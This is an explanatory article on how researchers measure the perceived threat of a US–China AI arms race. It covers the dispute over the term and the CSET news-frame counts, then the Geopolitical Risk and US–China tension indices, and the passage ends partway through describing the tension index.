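# Measuring the perceived threat of an AI arms race between states over time

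## What perceived threat from an AI arms race means

The perceived threat of an AI arms race is the harm that people expect from another state's efforts to gain military or strategic advantage through artificial intelligence. The expectation counts as perceived threat whether or not it proves right. Researchers track it through newspaper archives, opinion polls, surveys of specialists and officials' speeches. Most of this work concerns the United States and China, though some of it also covers Russia or the European Union.

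Talk of an AI arms race between states is about a decade old. In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that a global arms race would be almost inevitable if any major military power pressed ahead with AI weapons. Two years later Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading in AI would rule the world, and China set itself the goal of leading the field by 2030. Both statements open *Killer Apps* (2019), the Center for a New American Security's summary of an essay by Paul Scharre, who works at the think tank. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches competent people at most cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that a race narrative has taken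 hold in the United States, but that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

### The dispute over the term

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, accepts that states compete over military AI but denies that they are in an arms race. One reason he gives is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon. Its largest benefits to a state may come from civilian uses that raise productivity. He quotes Heather Roff, who wrote in 2019 that the arms race framing misrepresents how countries are competing.

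The rest of Scharre's case is about spending. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as simultaneous, abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic politics. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 20 to 25. Scharre grants that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions on capability and interdependence, but he thinks they fail the one on spending. One estimate put US military research and development on AI at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. Even doubling AI spending would have added only 0.7 percentage points to the growth of the whole budget. In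 an interview with the podcaster Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent and spoke of an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race.

The calculation is different for the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion for next-generation technology and autonomy, about 7 per cent of a total request of $1.45 trillion. That sum includes $53.6 billion for drones and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. A year earlier, the Pentagon had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the whole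 request 42 per cent above the previous budget. The technology line therefore equals about a tenth of the fiscal 2026 budget. If most of it were new money, it would bring growth close to Wallace's threshold even with no increase in other military spending.

Congress may never approve most of the request. The administration placed the $102.5 billion in a separate budget bill, and the annual spending bills contain far less. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports that officials wanted $54.6 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, but the House committee's bill has $1 billion for it. The drone money is also not all for AI. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* lists $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", $14.4 billion for counter-drone systems and $13.5 billion for moving supplies under attack. Wallace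 also required the rival's spending to surge at the same time, which American figures cannot show, and the rivalry to be the cause. General Steven Whitney, who helped present the request, pointed to drone warfare in Ukraine. So the request weakens a spending argument that rested on figures from 2020, but it does not establish an arms race in Wallace's sense.

Other researchers use the term without first applying the budget test. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, call arms race dynamics "already observable". In a literature review, *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, Heeks and He (2024) distinguish "AI race" and "AI competition", which describe a contest, from "AI arms race", which presents the other state as an external threat grave enough to call for exceptional measures. Writers who defend the stronger language cite the military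 uses of civilian AI, the security weaknesses it creates and the sums that states invest. Critics answer that such writing exaggerates China's abilities, and that American technology firms benefit from the fear when they resist regulation or seek public money. A word count that combines "race" with "arms race" therefore mixes reports of a contest with expressions of alarm.

### Why the perception matters even if the label is wrong

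Scharre thinks the talk can do harm. He describes the situation as a security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis defined in 1978 as one in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. If one state automates its forces to react faster, its rival may do the same for fear of being too slow, and both may end up with forces that act faster than their commanders can follow. Scharre finds a precedent in the First World War. Germany's interest in chemical weapons grew partly out of fear of French work on poison gas, and in the end both sides suffered more and neither gained much military advantage.

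Fear can also do harm more directly, if a government that expects to fall behind fields systems before testing them properly. Scharre considers this a greater danger to each country than falling behind. He gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors. Its developers were under schedule pressure and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. That pressure came from a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival, so although the case is good evidence that haste is dangerous, it is not evidence that fear of another state causes haste. Scharre also notes that militaries have strong reasons of their own to want reliable weapons.

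An unfounded fear can matter as much as a well-founded one. Heeks and He recall the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, two Soviet leads that did not exist but still shaped American policy. Rendall and colleagues worry about a crisis in which one government suspects that AI has given its enemy the means to destroy its nuclear forces in a first strike. Even a baseless suspicion might make that government quick to attack.

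### Capability times intent

The word "threat" can mean a warning that someone issues or a danger that someone sees. J. David Singer, writing about disarmament in 1958, was concerned with the danger that someone sees. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces to his paper a rule that defence analysts still use:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Both factors are the perceiver's estimates. Suppose that officials rate a rival's ability to harm them through AI at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its intent to do so at 0.5. Perceived threat is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Suppose the rival's AI then improves and the officials raise their capability rating to 0.9, but a successful summit lowers their intent rating to 0.3. Perceived threat falls to 0.27, although the rival is stronger. If either factor drops to zero, so does perceived threat. Greenhough gives the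 example of the end of the Cold War, when the threat vanished because the Soviet Union fell rather than because its estimated capability had gone.

The formula has no natural units, but its structure is useful because it makes the fear of a rival's strength proportional to how hostile people think the rival is. Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* similarly distinguishes the harm a rival can inflict from the perceived probability that it will do so. AI makes a rival's capability unusually hard to estimate. Analysts can count planes and missiles, but Rendall and colleagues expect different parties to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power.

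### Five things that a series might track

A chart titled "AI arms race fears" could show any of several things, only one of which is perceived threat in the strict sense.

| What the series tracks | What would record it |
|---|---|
| Attention | The number of articles that mention an AI race |
| Belief that a race exists | The share of poll respondents who think that the United States and China are in one |
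| Belief about who leads | The share who name China as the leader |
| Fear of the consequences | How much harm respondents expect from another state's AI, and how likely they think it is |
| Actual events | Export controls, weapons tests, budget increases |

Perceived threat is fear of the consequences of an arms race, and other beliefs about the race can change without it. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States led China by six to twelve months. He also said that "the threat is real", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. A poll that asked him only who was ahead would have missed his alarm, and another respondent could put China first and feel no fear. In Singer's terms, a question about who leads measures part of estimated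 capability but not estimated intent.

Belief in a race is also distinct from fear of its results. Scharre, for example, denies that there is an arms race but worries about what the belief in one will lead to. Media attention is an even weaker indicator of perceived threat, because an article that debunks the phrase "AI arms race" adds as much to a simple count as one that warns of a race. Newspapers also report events whether or not anyone's fear has changed, which is why some news indices separate articles about feared events from articles about events that have happened.

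### Whose perception

The public can perceive different threats from the elite, meaning the officials, legislators, military officers and specialists who make or advise on policy. Officials have secret intelligence and can act on what they believe. Most citizens learn about the rivalry from the news, but their views still limit or encourage what leaders do.

Researchers also have different kinds of evidence about the two groups. Pollsters can repeatedly ask samples of citizens the same question. Senior officials seldom answer questionnaires, so researchers rely on their public statements, which officials may make for purposes other than reporting their beliefs. Critics whose work Heeks and He review argue that American firms stress the Chinese threat to obtain lighter regulation, and that China's central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments and companies.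 If they are right, official statements may considerably overstate the threat that officials privately perceive. That is a reason for caution about the view at CSET, a Georgetown University centre that has studied how news articles frame AI, that this framing indicates both public and elite opinion.

Timing matters for elites as well. In *How leaders perceive security dangers*, Oren (2025) objects to accounts that treat leaders as processors of information and ignore how they experience a danger as it unfolds. A single interview or survey records one moment of that experience.

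### Index, correlation and validity

An index is a number that researchers calculate by the same rule for each day, month or year to compare dates. Heeks and He found 12 sources on Google Scholar that used the term "AI cold war" in 2019 and 24 in 2023. If 2019 is set at 100, an index of the term would be 200 in 2023. Dividing each count by a total, called the denominator, can reverse the direction of a trend. For example, if the denominator were all scholarly work on AI in each year, and that total had tripled, the term's share would have fallen by a third.

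A correlation measures how closely two series move together, on a scale from −1 (always in opposite directions) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (in perfect step). Two unrelated series can correlate strongly simply because both rise over time. Suppose an index of race talk is 10, 22, 28 and 40 over four years, while the number of households with a video subscription is 50, 55, 65 and 70 million. These levels correlate at 0.96, but the yearly changes, which are 12, 6 and 12 for the index and 5, 10 and 5 million for the subscriptions, correlate at −1. Almost everything related to AI has gone up, so comparing changes is often more informative than comparing levels.

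Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its makers say it measures. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing. For example, a news index of perceived AI threat should rise when polls find more people afraid of another state's AI. It has discriminant validity if it is distinct from measures of other things. Suppose the index correlates at 0.6 with the poll and at 0.9 with a plain count of articles about AI. The correlation with the poll is encouraging, but the higher correlation with the article count suggests that the index mostly measures attention to AI.

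Researchers need not require the index to be uncorrelated with everything else, since attention and fear may well rise together for good reasons. It is harder to distinguish fear from the events that provoke it. A new export ban can frighten readers and fill newspapers in the same week, so a correlation between the index and the poll does not by itself show that the index measures fear rather than export bans.

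## Counting race and arms race language in the news

The cheapest way to follow talk of an AI race is to count the newspaper articles that contain it. A count can cover years when nobody ran a poll, and anyone with access to the same archive can repeat it. Early tallies were crude. In 2018 Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that "AI arms race" had fewer than 300 Google results before 2016 and more than 50,000 when they wrote. The phrase had clearly spread, but web pages about AI had also multiplied, and Google totals don't show how much of the increase was due to that growth.

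### The two Georgetown studies

CSET made the first systematic attempts. For *Mainframes* (2020), its researchers searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 by the news agency Reuters, the defence news site Defense One and the journal *Foreign Affairs*. They looked for the competition frame, which presents AI as a race or contest between two or more actors. The actors could be companies as well as governments, and the contest did not have to be military. Phrases that counted included "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent".

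The researchers also classified the uses by purpose: motivation (arguing that something had to change), explanation (describing the state of the world) or critique of the frame itself. Explanation was the most common, though a growing share of articles contained motivation or critique. Both were more common in Defense One, which mixes opinion and analysis with news, than in Reuters. In the United States, the people most often associated with motivational uses came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Measuring threat requires this classification because a plain count doesn't distinguish criticism of the frame from alarm about a race.

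A year later, the same team ran a far larger search for *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021). It covered 7.9 million articles from 2012 to 2020, drawn from 325 American sources in LexisNexis, a commercial news archive. They found 125,567 articles that mentioned AI and 1,702 uses of the competition frame. They also counted three other frames for comparison: "killer robots" (480 uses), "world without work" (688) and "economic gold rush" (670). This time they did not report the purpose of each use.

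The competition frame was the most common of the four, but it appeared in only about 1.4 per cent of the articles that mentioned AI, and in roughly one of every 4,600 articles in the whole search. More than 95 per cent of the AI articles used none of the four frames. Many were routine financial reports or advertised a product.

### The 20-character rule

The 125,567 articles were too many to read, so the team used a keyword method, which classifies an article by whether it contains listed words. They took the words from their earlier work, in which they annotated 10,000 articles by hand. An article counted as using the competition frame if "AI" or "artificial intelligence" appeared within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "battle", "competition", "conflict", "rivalry", "superiority" or "strategic advantage".

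The limit excludes accidental matches, such as an article that mentions AI in its first paragraph and a football rivalry in its last. "AI arms race" qualifies because only a space separates the two terms, but "the arms race between the United States and China over AI" has 42 characters between "arms race" and "AI", which is too many. Shortening "United States" to "US" still leaves 31, which also exceeds the limit. The search therefore misses an article containing this phrase unless another sentence in it qualifies, even though the phrase describes the rivalry that a measure of interstate threat should record.

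The rule, as Imbrie and colleagues describe it, would also count irrelevant text, such as "AI helps battle wildfires" or a press release that congratulates the winners of a student "AI competition". A literal search for "AI" would also miss "A.I.", so it could undercount articles in newspapers that print the full stops. For example, Writing, Rhetoric, and AI (2026), a university course site, lists a *New York Times* article from April 2026 whose headline refers to the "Global A.I. Arms Race".

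In a small audit, Imbrie and colleagues read 250 articles that mentioned AI and compared their own judgment with the automatic result. They found "only six" in which the search had missed a frame. If that rate of 2.4 per cent holds for the whole set of AI articles, the search missed about 3,000, almost as many as the 3,207 in which it found one of the four frames. The search may therefore have found only about half of such articles. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and the true number of misses could plausibly lie anywhere between about 1,100 and 6,300.

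A search that misses this many uses can still show the right direction of a trend if it misses the same fraction every year, although the level will be too low. The trend becomes less reliable if writers change their vocabulary, for example from "arms race" to "dominance", and the fraction missed changes as a result. It is harder to judge how often the search counted articles it should have excluded, because the team published no error rate for the articles it counted.

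### Why the count rose while the share peaked in 2015

Both Georgetown studies found that the number of articles using the competition frame grew, but that the frame's share of AI articles peaked in 2015. In the larger study, the share then fell before levelling out, but was still higher in 2020 than in 2012.

The explanation is the growth in the number of AI articles. Of the 1,702 uses in the larger study, 728 date from 2020. These made up 1.3 per cent of that year's AI articles, which implies that about 56,000 articles mentioned AI in 2020, some 45 per cent of the total for all nine years. The previous eight years together had 974 uses in about 70,000 AI articles, or 1.4 per cent. Race language therefore appeared far more often in 2020 than in an average earlier year, but an article about AI was no more likely to contain it.

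Coverage of AI had been growing at a similar speed for some time. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites a finding by Brantner and Saurwein that about 40 per cent of the mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 came in 2018. The growth continued after the Georgetown series ended. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) used data from Media Cloud, a database of online news, to show that the share of American and Brazilian articles mentioning AI had increased since January 2022.

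Invented numbers show how two reasonable denominators can give opposite trends. Suppose an archive holds 100,000 articles in each of two years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All articles | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Articles that mention AI | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Articles that use the competition frame | 30 | 60 |
| Frame as a share of all articles | 0.03% | 0.06% |
| Frame as a share of AI articles | 3% | 1.5% |

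Race talk has doubled as a share of all articles and halved as a share of AI articles. A simple identity connects the two results:

share of all articles = share of AI articles × (AI articles ÷ all articles)

The share of all articles that mention an AI race is 3% × 1% = 0.03% in the first year and 1.5% × 4% = 0.06% in the second. It doubled because AI coverage quadrupled, while the proportion of that coverage mentioning a race only halved.

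Race language as a share of all articles measures salience, or how often a news reader will come across the idea of an AI race, while its share of AI articles measures how writers describe AI. *Mainframes* interprets the fall in the second share after 2015 as a sign that reporting on AI had become more sophisticated and diverse, which is a fair reading. But readers do not become less afraid of China because newspapers also start covering other AI topics, such as chatbots and homework. The share of all articles is probably the better guide to public fear, but *Contending Frames* does not give the yearly totals needed to calculate it.

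The mix of sources can also change the share. PR Newswire, a service that distributes press releases, supplied 28 per cent of the AI articles in the larger study, and *The New York Times* supplied 3 per cent. These percentages and the number of uses in each source imply that the competition frame appeared in about 1.1 per cent of PR Newswire's AI items and about 2.8 per cent of the newspaper's. In an archive of only these two sources, if press releases grew from a quarter of the AI articles to half, the overall share would drop from about 2.4 to 1.95 per cent even if the share within each source stayed the same.

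Imbrie and colleagues did not adjust for such changes in the archive, and they included some sources that appear only in 2020. They report that their main conclusions hold either way. They also caution that LexisNexis lacked several important outlets, including *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post*, and that adding or removing sources would change the results.

### Is the count a barometer of opinion?

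*Mainframes* calls the framing of AI a "barometer" of both public and elite opinion, and *Contending Frames* repeats the claim for public perceptions. If the claim is right, the count should rise when people become more worried about a rival state and not rise much for other reasons. *Contending Frames* does not compare its series with any opinion poll, so the claim can be judged only by what the count contains.

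Articles with the competition frame include a good deal of business news. AI companies accounted for 36 per cent of the organisations mentioned in them, other companies for 20 per cent, US government bodies for 17 per cent and foreign governments for 1.4 per cent. The last figure may be too low, since a reporter who writes "China" has named a country rather than an organisation. Google appeared more often than any other organisation. Imbrie and colleagues acknowledge that the frame covers both geopolitical and business competition, and they suggest that later studies separate rivalry between states from companies' competition for talent.

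Narrowing the search to "arms race" would not fully solve this problem. *Jockeying for attention*, a 2024 guide for reporters from the Reynolds Journalism Institute, cites a *Wall Street Journal* article called "How Apple Fell Behind in the AI Arms Race". The article quotes a developer on the shortcomings of Siri, Apple's digital assistant, and does not involve one state threatening another.

Much of the count comes from press releases rather than journalism. PR Newswire supplied 380 of the 1,702 uses, more than any other source, while *The New York Times* supplied 105. Two other press release services, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied 99 and 30, which brings the three services' share to 30 per cent. The organisations that pay for press releases are usually trying to sell something or attract investors, so a company that promises its customers a strategic advantage through AI is advertising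 a product, not expressing fear of China.

Articles that reject the race idea also raise the count. Pascal and Hwang (2019) argued in *Foreign Policy* that socially useful applications of AI would benefit from joint investment led by the United States and China, but in their headline, "Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race", the two search terms are only ten characters apart. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) calls the race "more a convenient fiction" than a real conflict, but it also contains the words "AI outruns the U.S. competition", which would meet the 20-character rule. In June 2026 a Cambridge team published *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), an anthology of essays against the arms race metaphor, and any review that gave its title would also count. Such criticism is likely to increase just when the race idea is most popular, so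 its effect does not cancel out over time, and the count can keep rising after informed opinion has begun to turn against the idea.

The date of the peak is another reason for doubt. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fear of losing an AI race with China to 2017, when the Chinese government published its plan to lead the field by 2030. The Georgetown share peaked in 2015, the year researchers warned of a global arms race in their open letter against AI weapons. The "killer robots" frame also reached its highest share that year, which Imbrie and colleagues connect with the publicity work of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Some of the 2015 peak in the competition frame may therefore reflect coverage of people who feared the weapons, whichever country built them.

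Counts of race language can also rise because interested parties pay to spread it. Transformer reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* the day after Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration, telling him that America must win the "AI War". Later that year the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, traces the use of the race as an argument against regulation to the mid-2010s. Neither publication estimates how much news coverage began as publicity. Even that estimate would not show how well a count reflects perceived threat, because a campaign that raises the count may also frighten readers, or it may persuade nobody.

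A few reporters can have a similar effect. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* cites a study of 3,098 articles from four American and British outlets over 11 years, in which a single journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200. If one or two such writers start using a phrase more or less often, the series will rise or fall.

*Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* reports a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.94 between the share of articles that mention AI and the popularity of AI as a Google search. News coverage and public curiosity about AI have evidently grown together, which alone could produce so high a correlation. The result suggests that news counts can follow public attention, but it does not extend to fear or to states other than Brazil. A count of race language is a reasonable measure of how prominent the idea of a race is in the press, and the Georgetown figures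 support little more than that.

*Contending Frames* reports that the competition frame became less common in specialist foreign policy outlets after 2015 but remained prevalent in general ones. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that tougher talk among specialists encouraged the wider public to see a competition. The sequence is compatible with ideas spreading from elites to the public, but it could also have occurred if both groups of outlets had responded to the same events at different speeds.

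### Counts since 2020

Nobody appears to have continued the Georgetown series, so it doesn't cover the years when a series on the AI rivalry would be most useful. It ends before the American export controls on advanced chips in October 2022, the release of ChatGPT a month later, and the alarm in Washington over the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in January 2025.

None of the related published work fills the gap. *A 'New Arms Race'?* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) compared 3,055 articles from *The Washington Post* and Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*, using word lists and named entity recognition, which identifies the names of people, places and organisations in a text. *The Washington Post* appeared more critical of AI, while the Hong Kong paper presented it as a source of economic growth and global influence. The technique could help a future count separate mentions of countries, such as China,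 from mentions of companies, such as Google, but the study does not provide a continuing index.

*Yellow Techno-Peril*, an article about anti-Chinese language in American coverage, describes arms race rhetoric as increasingly prominent over the previous five years. Its author found articles through daily Google alerts in 2022 and 2023 and selected the relevant ones by hand. This method suits close reading but cannot show how much the rhetoric grew. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, studied 300,000 words about AI by politicians, companies, campaigners and members of the public in the EU, the UK and the United States. Race and war were among the four dominant frames, but the sample is not a time series and does not consist of news.

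More recent projects have moved away from word lists. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) examines the lessons that readers could draw from 12,924 news stories published since 2022 in North America, the Middle East, China and India. North American stories emphasise caution more than innovation or collaboration, but that caution may be about jobs or safety rather than a foreign power. *The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* (2026) uses a language model to classify more than 100,000 American and Chinese documents from 2001 to 2025 by how each country describes the other, but it covers the rivalry in general rather than AI.

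As of December 2026, no published index appears to track how much of a threat states see in one another's AI. The AI-GPR Index, which Iacoviello and Tong (2026) calculate from about five million newspaper articles, measures geopolitical risk of every kind. The "AI" in its name refers to the language model used to read the articles.

The Georgetown count would not be especially hard to extend, since Imbrie and colleagues published their search patterns and code. To measure perceived threat between states, a new version would need to use a fixed set of newspapers, leave out the press release services, and count only articles that name at least two rival states or their governments. People would also need to read a sample from every year to catch changes in vocabulary and to separate warnings about the race from criticism of the idea. Even then, the count would not distinguish an article about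 a new export ban from one about what China might one day do with AI.

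## Keyword indices of geopolitical risk and US–China tension

Economists have tested some news indices far more thoroughly than CSET tested its count. The best known, the Geopolitical Risk (GPR) index, covers wars and terrorism in general and separates articles about feared events from articles about events that have happened. Two other indices, one of tension between the United States and China and one of economic uncertainty about AI, are closer to the AI rivalry. None of the three measures fear of another state's AI, but their makers have published the word lists, so anyone can work out how each index would classify an article about an AI arms race.

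### Building the Geopolitical Risk index

In *Measuring Geopolitical Risk*, the Federal Reserve economists Caldara and Iacoviello (2022) define geopolitical risk broadly. It covers wars, terrorism and other tensions that disturb peaceful relations between states, whether these events are only feared, have begun or are getting worse. They admit that "risk" is a slight misnomer because the definition includes wars already under way.

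The main index begins in 1985 and uses ten newspapers. Six are American (*The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, *The Wall Street Journal*, *USA Today*, the *Chicago Tribune* and the *Los Angeles Times*), three are British (*The Guardian*, the *Financial Times* and *The Daily Telegraph*) and one is Canadian (*The Globe and Mail*). A longer version begins in 1900 and uses three of the American papers.

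To choose their search words, Caldara and Iacoviello consulted two geopolitics books and a large collection of historical American English. They also compared newspaper front pages from days of high tension with those from ordinary days. "Crisis", for example, made up 0.25 per cent of the words on tense days and 0.04 per cent on an average day. They then arranged the words in eight categories. An article fits a category only if it contains a word from each of two lists.

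| Category | An article needs | Share of the index, 1960–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| War threats | A war word near a threat word, such as "fear" or "warn" | 9.2% |
| Peace threats | A peace word near a disruption word, such as "reject" | 2.7% |
| Military buildup | A military word and a buildup word, such as "blockade" | 25.8% |
| Nuclear threats | A nuclear weapons phrase and a threat word | 16.0% |
| Terrorist threats | A terrorism word near a threat word | 5.0% |
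| Beginning of war | A war word near a word such as "outbreak" | 10.7% |
| Escalation of war | A word such as "troops" near a word such as "attack" | 15.3% |
| Terrorist acts | A terrorism word near a word such as "bomb" | 15.2% |

The top five categories form the threats part of the index and the other three form the acts part. "Near" means within two words, so "fears of war" qualifies, but an article that mentions a war in one paragraph and fears of inflation in another does not. In the military buildup and nuclear categories, however, the two terms can be anywhere in the article. Together, these two categories make up about 42 per cent of the index since 1960.

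The search then discards any article that contains an excluded word, such as "movie", "book", "sport", "music", "game", "history", "racing" or "cancer". This is meant to remove film reviews, match reports, obituaries of generals and other articles that use the vocabulary of war without reporting a present danger.

For the denominator, Caldara and Iacoviello use all the articles in the same newspapers. In practice they count those that contain all seven of the words "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "at" and "in", which leaves out headlines and one-line items. Finally they scale the monthly share so that its average for 1985–2019 is 100:

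index = 100 × (share of articles this month ÷ average monthly share, 1985–2019)

If the average share is 3 per cent, a month in which 1,800 of 30,000 articles qualify, or 6 per cent, has an index of 200. Because the denominator is all articles, the GPR measures how prominent geopolitical danger is in the news, and heavy coverage of other events will lower it slightly. Caldara and Iacoviello last changed the search terms in 2021 and were still publishing daily and monthly updates in September 2026.

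### How well it works for war and terrorism

In the larger part of the audit, researchers read 7,365 articles from the long-run archive and built a second index from their own judgments, which has a year-by-year correlation of 0.93 with the automatic one. They also read 2,400 articles that the search had selected and found that 79 per cent discussed high or rising tension. The other 21 per cent were false positives, many of which recalled past wars or personal experiences of them. Fewer than 1 per cent of the selected articles reported low or falling tension, so the GPR largely avoids a weakness of race counts, which rise even when writers criticise the idea of a race.

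In the audit reported in Caldara and Iacoviello's *Online Appendix* (2021), the false-positive rate rises from 21 to 27 per cent without the word exclusions, and to 40 per cent if the paired words can be anywhere in an article. Errors may therefore be more common in the military buildup category, which does not limit the distance between paired words. That category matters most for AI because it contains the words "arms" and "weapon".

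The share of relevant articles that the search misses is harder to measure, but the audit's figures allow a rough estimate. The long-run archive has about 10,000 articles a month, of which some 1,600 mention war, the military, geopolitics or terrorism. Readers judged that 33 per cent of a sample of these discussed rising tension, which implies about 530 articles a month. In a small sample of the remaining articles, the figure was 2.6 per cent, which adds about 220 for a total of 750. The search selects 360 articles a month, or 3.6 per cent of the archive, and about 285 of them are correct at the audited error rate. It therefore finds perhaps four in ten of the articles that a human reader would include.

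The correlation of 0.93 suggests that the GPR still follows the trend for wars and terrorism, whose vocabulary Caldara and Iacoviello studied across a 120-year period, but nobody has shown that it follows the trend for AI.

As another check, Caldara and Iacoviello and their assistants scored 44,000 front pages of *The New York Times* from 1900 to 2019. A day scored 0 if no headline above the fold concerned geopolitical tension, 1 if a lesser headline did, 2 if the lead headline did and 5 if a banner across the page did. The main article reports a correlation of 0.86 between these scores and the index, but an appendix table gives 0.86 only for 1900–1959, a period that includes both world wars, and 0.76 for the whole period. For the years since 1960, which are more relevant to a user interested in AI, the correlation is 0.58, so each series accounts for only about a third of the variation in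 the other.

The choice of newspapers makes less difference. The indices from American and foreign papers correlate at 0.88, and those from left-leaning and right-leaning papers at 0.87. Caldara and Iacoviello acknowledge that they assume, without a formal test, that newspapers mention geopolitical risks about as readily as the wider population does. They also warn that the index may miss dangers that develop over many years, such as the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe. Competition over AI, which proceeds through investment, research and procurement, could easily be such a case.

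### Three sentences about an AI arms race

Three invented sentences show how the search would treat the subject. Each stands for a complete article.

| Sentence | Listed words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Officials fear that the United States is losing an AI arms race to China." | "Arms" (military), "fear" (threat) | Not counted |
| "The United States announced sanctions on Chinese firms that supply AI for weapons." | "Weapons" (military), "sanctions" (buildup) | Counted |
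| "Generals warn of war as the United States and China are racing to build AI weapons." | "Warn" near "war" (war threat), "racing" (excluded) | Thrown out |

The sentence about officials does not qualify, even though it plainly expresses a perceived threat. "Arms" is a listed military word, but it must appear with a buildup word, and "race" is not one. "Fear" is a listed threat word, but it must appear within two words of a word such as "war" or "conflict". The article would have counted if the sentence had used "arms buildup" instead of "arms race".

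The sentence about sanctions counts because "sanction" is a buildup word. If the United States had announced "export controls" instead, the article would not have counted, since that phrase is not on the list. Export controls on advanced chips are among the main measures the US government has taken against Chinese AI. The index will capture some coverage of them, but only because many reports also mention sanctions and the military. The index also puts the sanctions article under threats, although the sanctions are an action a government has already taken.

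The generals' warning of war would normally qualify, but the search discards the article because it says the two countries are "racing" rather than "rushing". The exclusion was meant to remove articles about horse and car racing. The search also discards articles that call AI a "game changer" or describe the largest technology investment "in history". If writers say "racing" more often as the idea of an AI race spreads, the search will discard more articles about AI just when there are more to find.

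The published versions of the query also differ slightly. The main article lists "tax" and "trial" among the excluded words, but the appendix query does not. The appendix also adds "offensive" to the buildup words, so an article about "offensive AI weapons" would qualify only under that version.

A full article has more chances than a single sentence both to qualify for the index and to contain an excluded word. A long feature on military AI might be included because it mentions sanctions on Russia, or excluded because it mentions the history of computing. Neither mention has much to do with how threatening the article makes China's AI sound.

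A researcher could try to isolate AI by keeping only the GPR articles that also mention it. Caldara and Iacoviello build their country indices in a similar way. Their China index counts GPR articles that also name China or one of its major cities, and it reflects an American perspective because it relies on American newspapers. An AI version would measure how often AI comes up in coverage of war, terrorism and sanctions. That would be useful, but the index would rise with reports of AI-guided drones in Ukraine and would still miss officials' fear of losing a race to China.

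The overall index can show even less about fear of AI. CSET found the competition frame in about one of every 4,600 articles, whereas about one in 32 articles in the three-newspaper archive since 1960 has met the GPR's conditions. Even if every article with the competition frame had newly met those conditions, they would have added less than one point to an index that averages 100. A high or low GPR reading is therefore no evidence of how much people fear AI. The newer Iacoviello and Tong index uses a language model instead of word lists, which removes the problem of "race" and "racing", but AI still makes up too small a share of the news to affect the index much.

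### The US–China Tension index

The GPR also gives little weight to economic rivalry. For a related measure based on companies' calls with investors, Caldara and Iacoviello at first listed "China" as a geopolitical word, then removed it because many matches in 2019 seemed to be about the trade war. An index built for the US–China relationship needs a different vocabulary. *U.S.-China Tension* (Rogers, Sun and Sun, 2024) derives its vocabulary from the news.

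They drew a random 5 per cent, about 4,000, of the articles in major American newspapers that mentioned both countries. Six research assistants at the Federal Reserve read these and picked out more than 900 that discussed rising tension. The K-means algorithm then grouped the selected articles by the words they shared. The grouping was easiest to interpret with three clusters, which concerned economics, security and ideology.

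Next, the researchers gave two more algorithms a few seed words for each cluster, such as "trade" for economics, "military" for security and "human rights" for ideology. The algorithms returned other words that tended to appear in the same kinds of articles. The researchers kept the words that made sense and removed some that caused false matches, including Chinese leaders' surnames.

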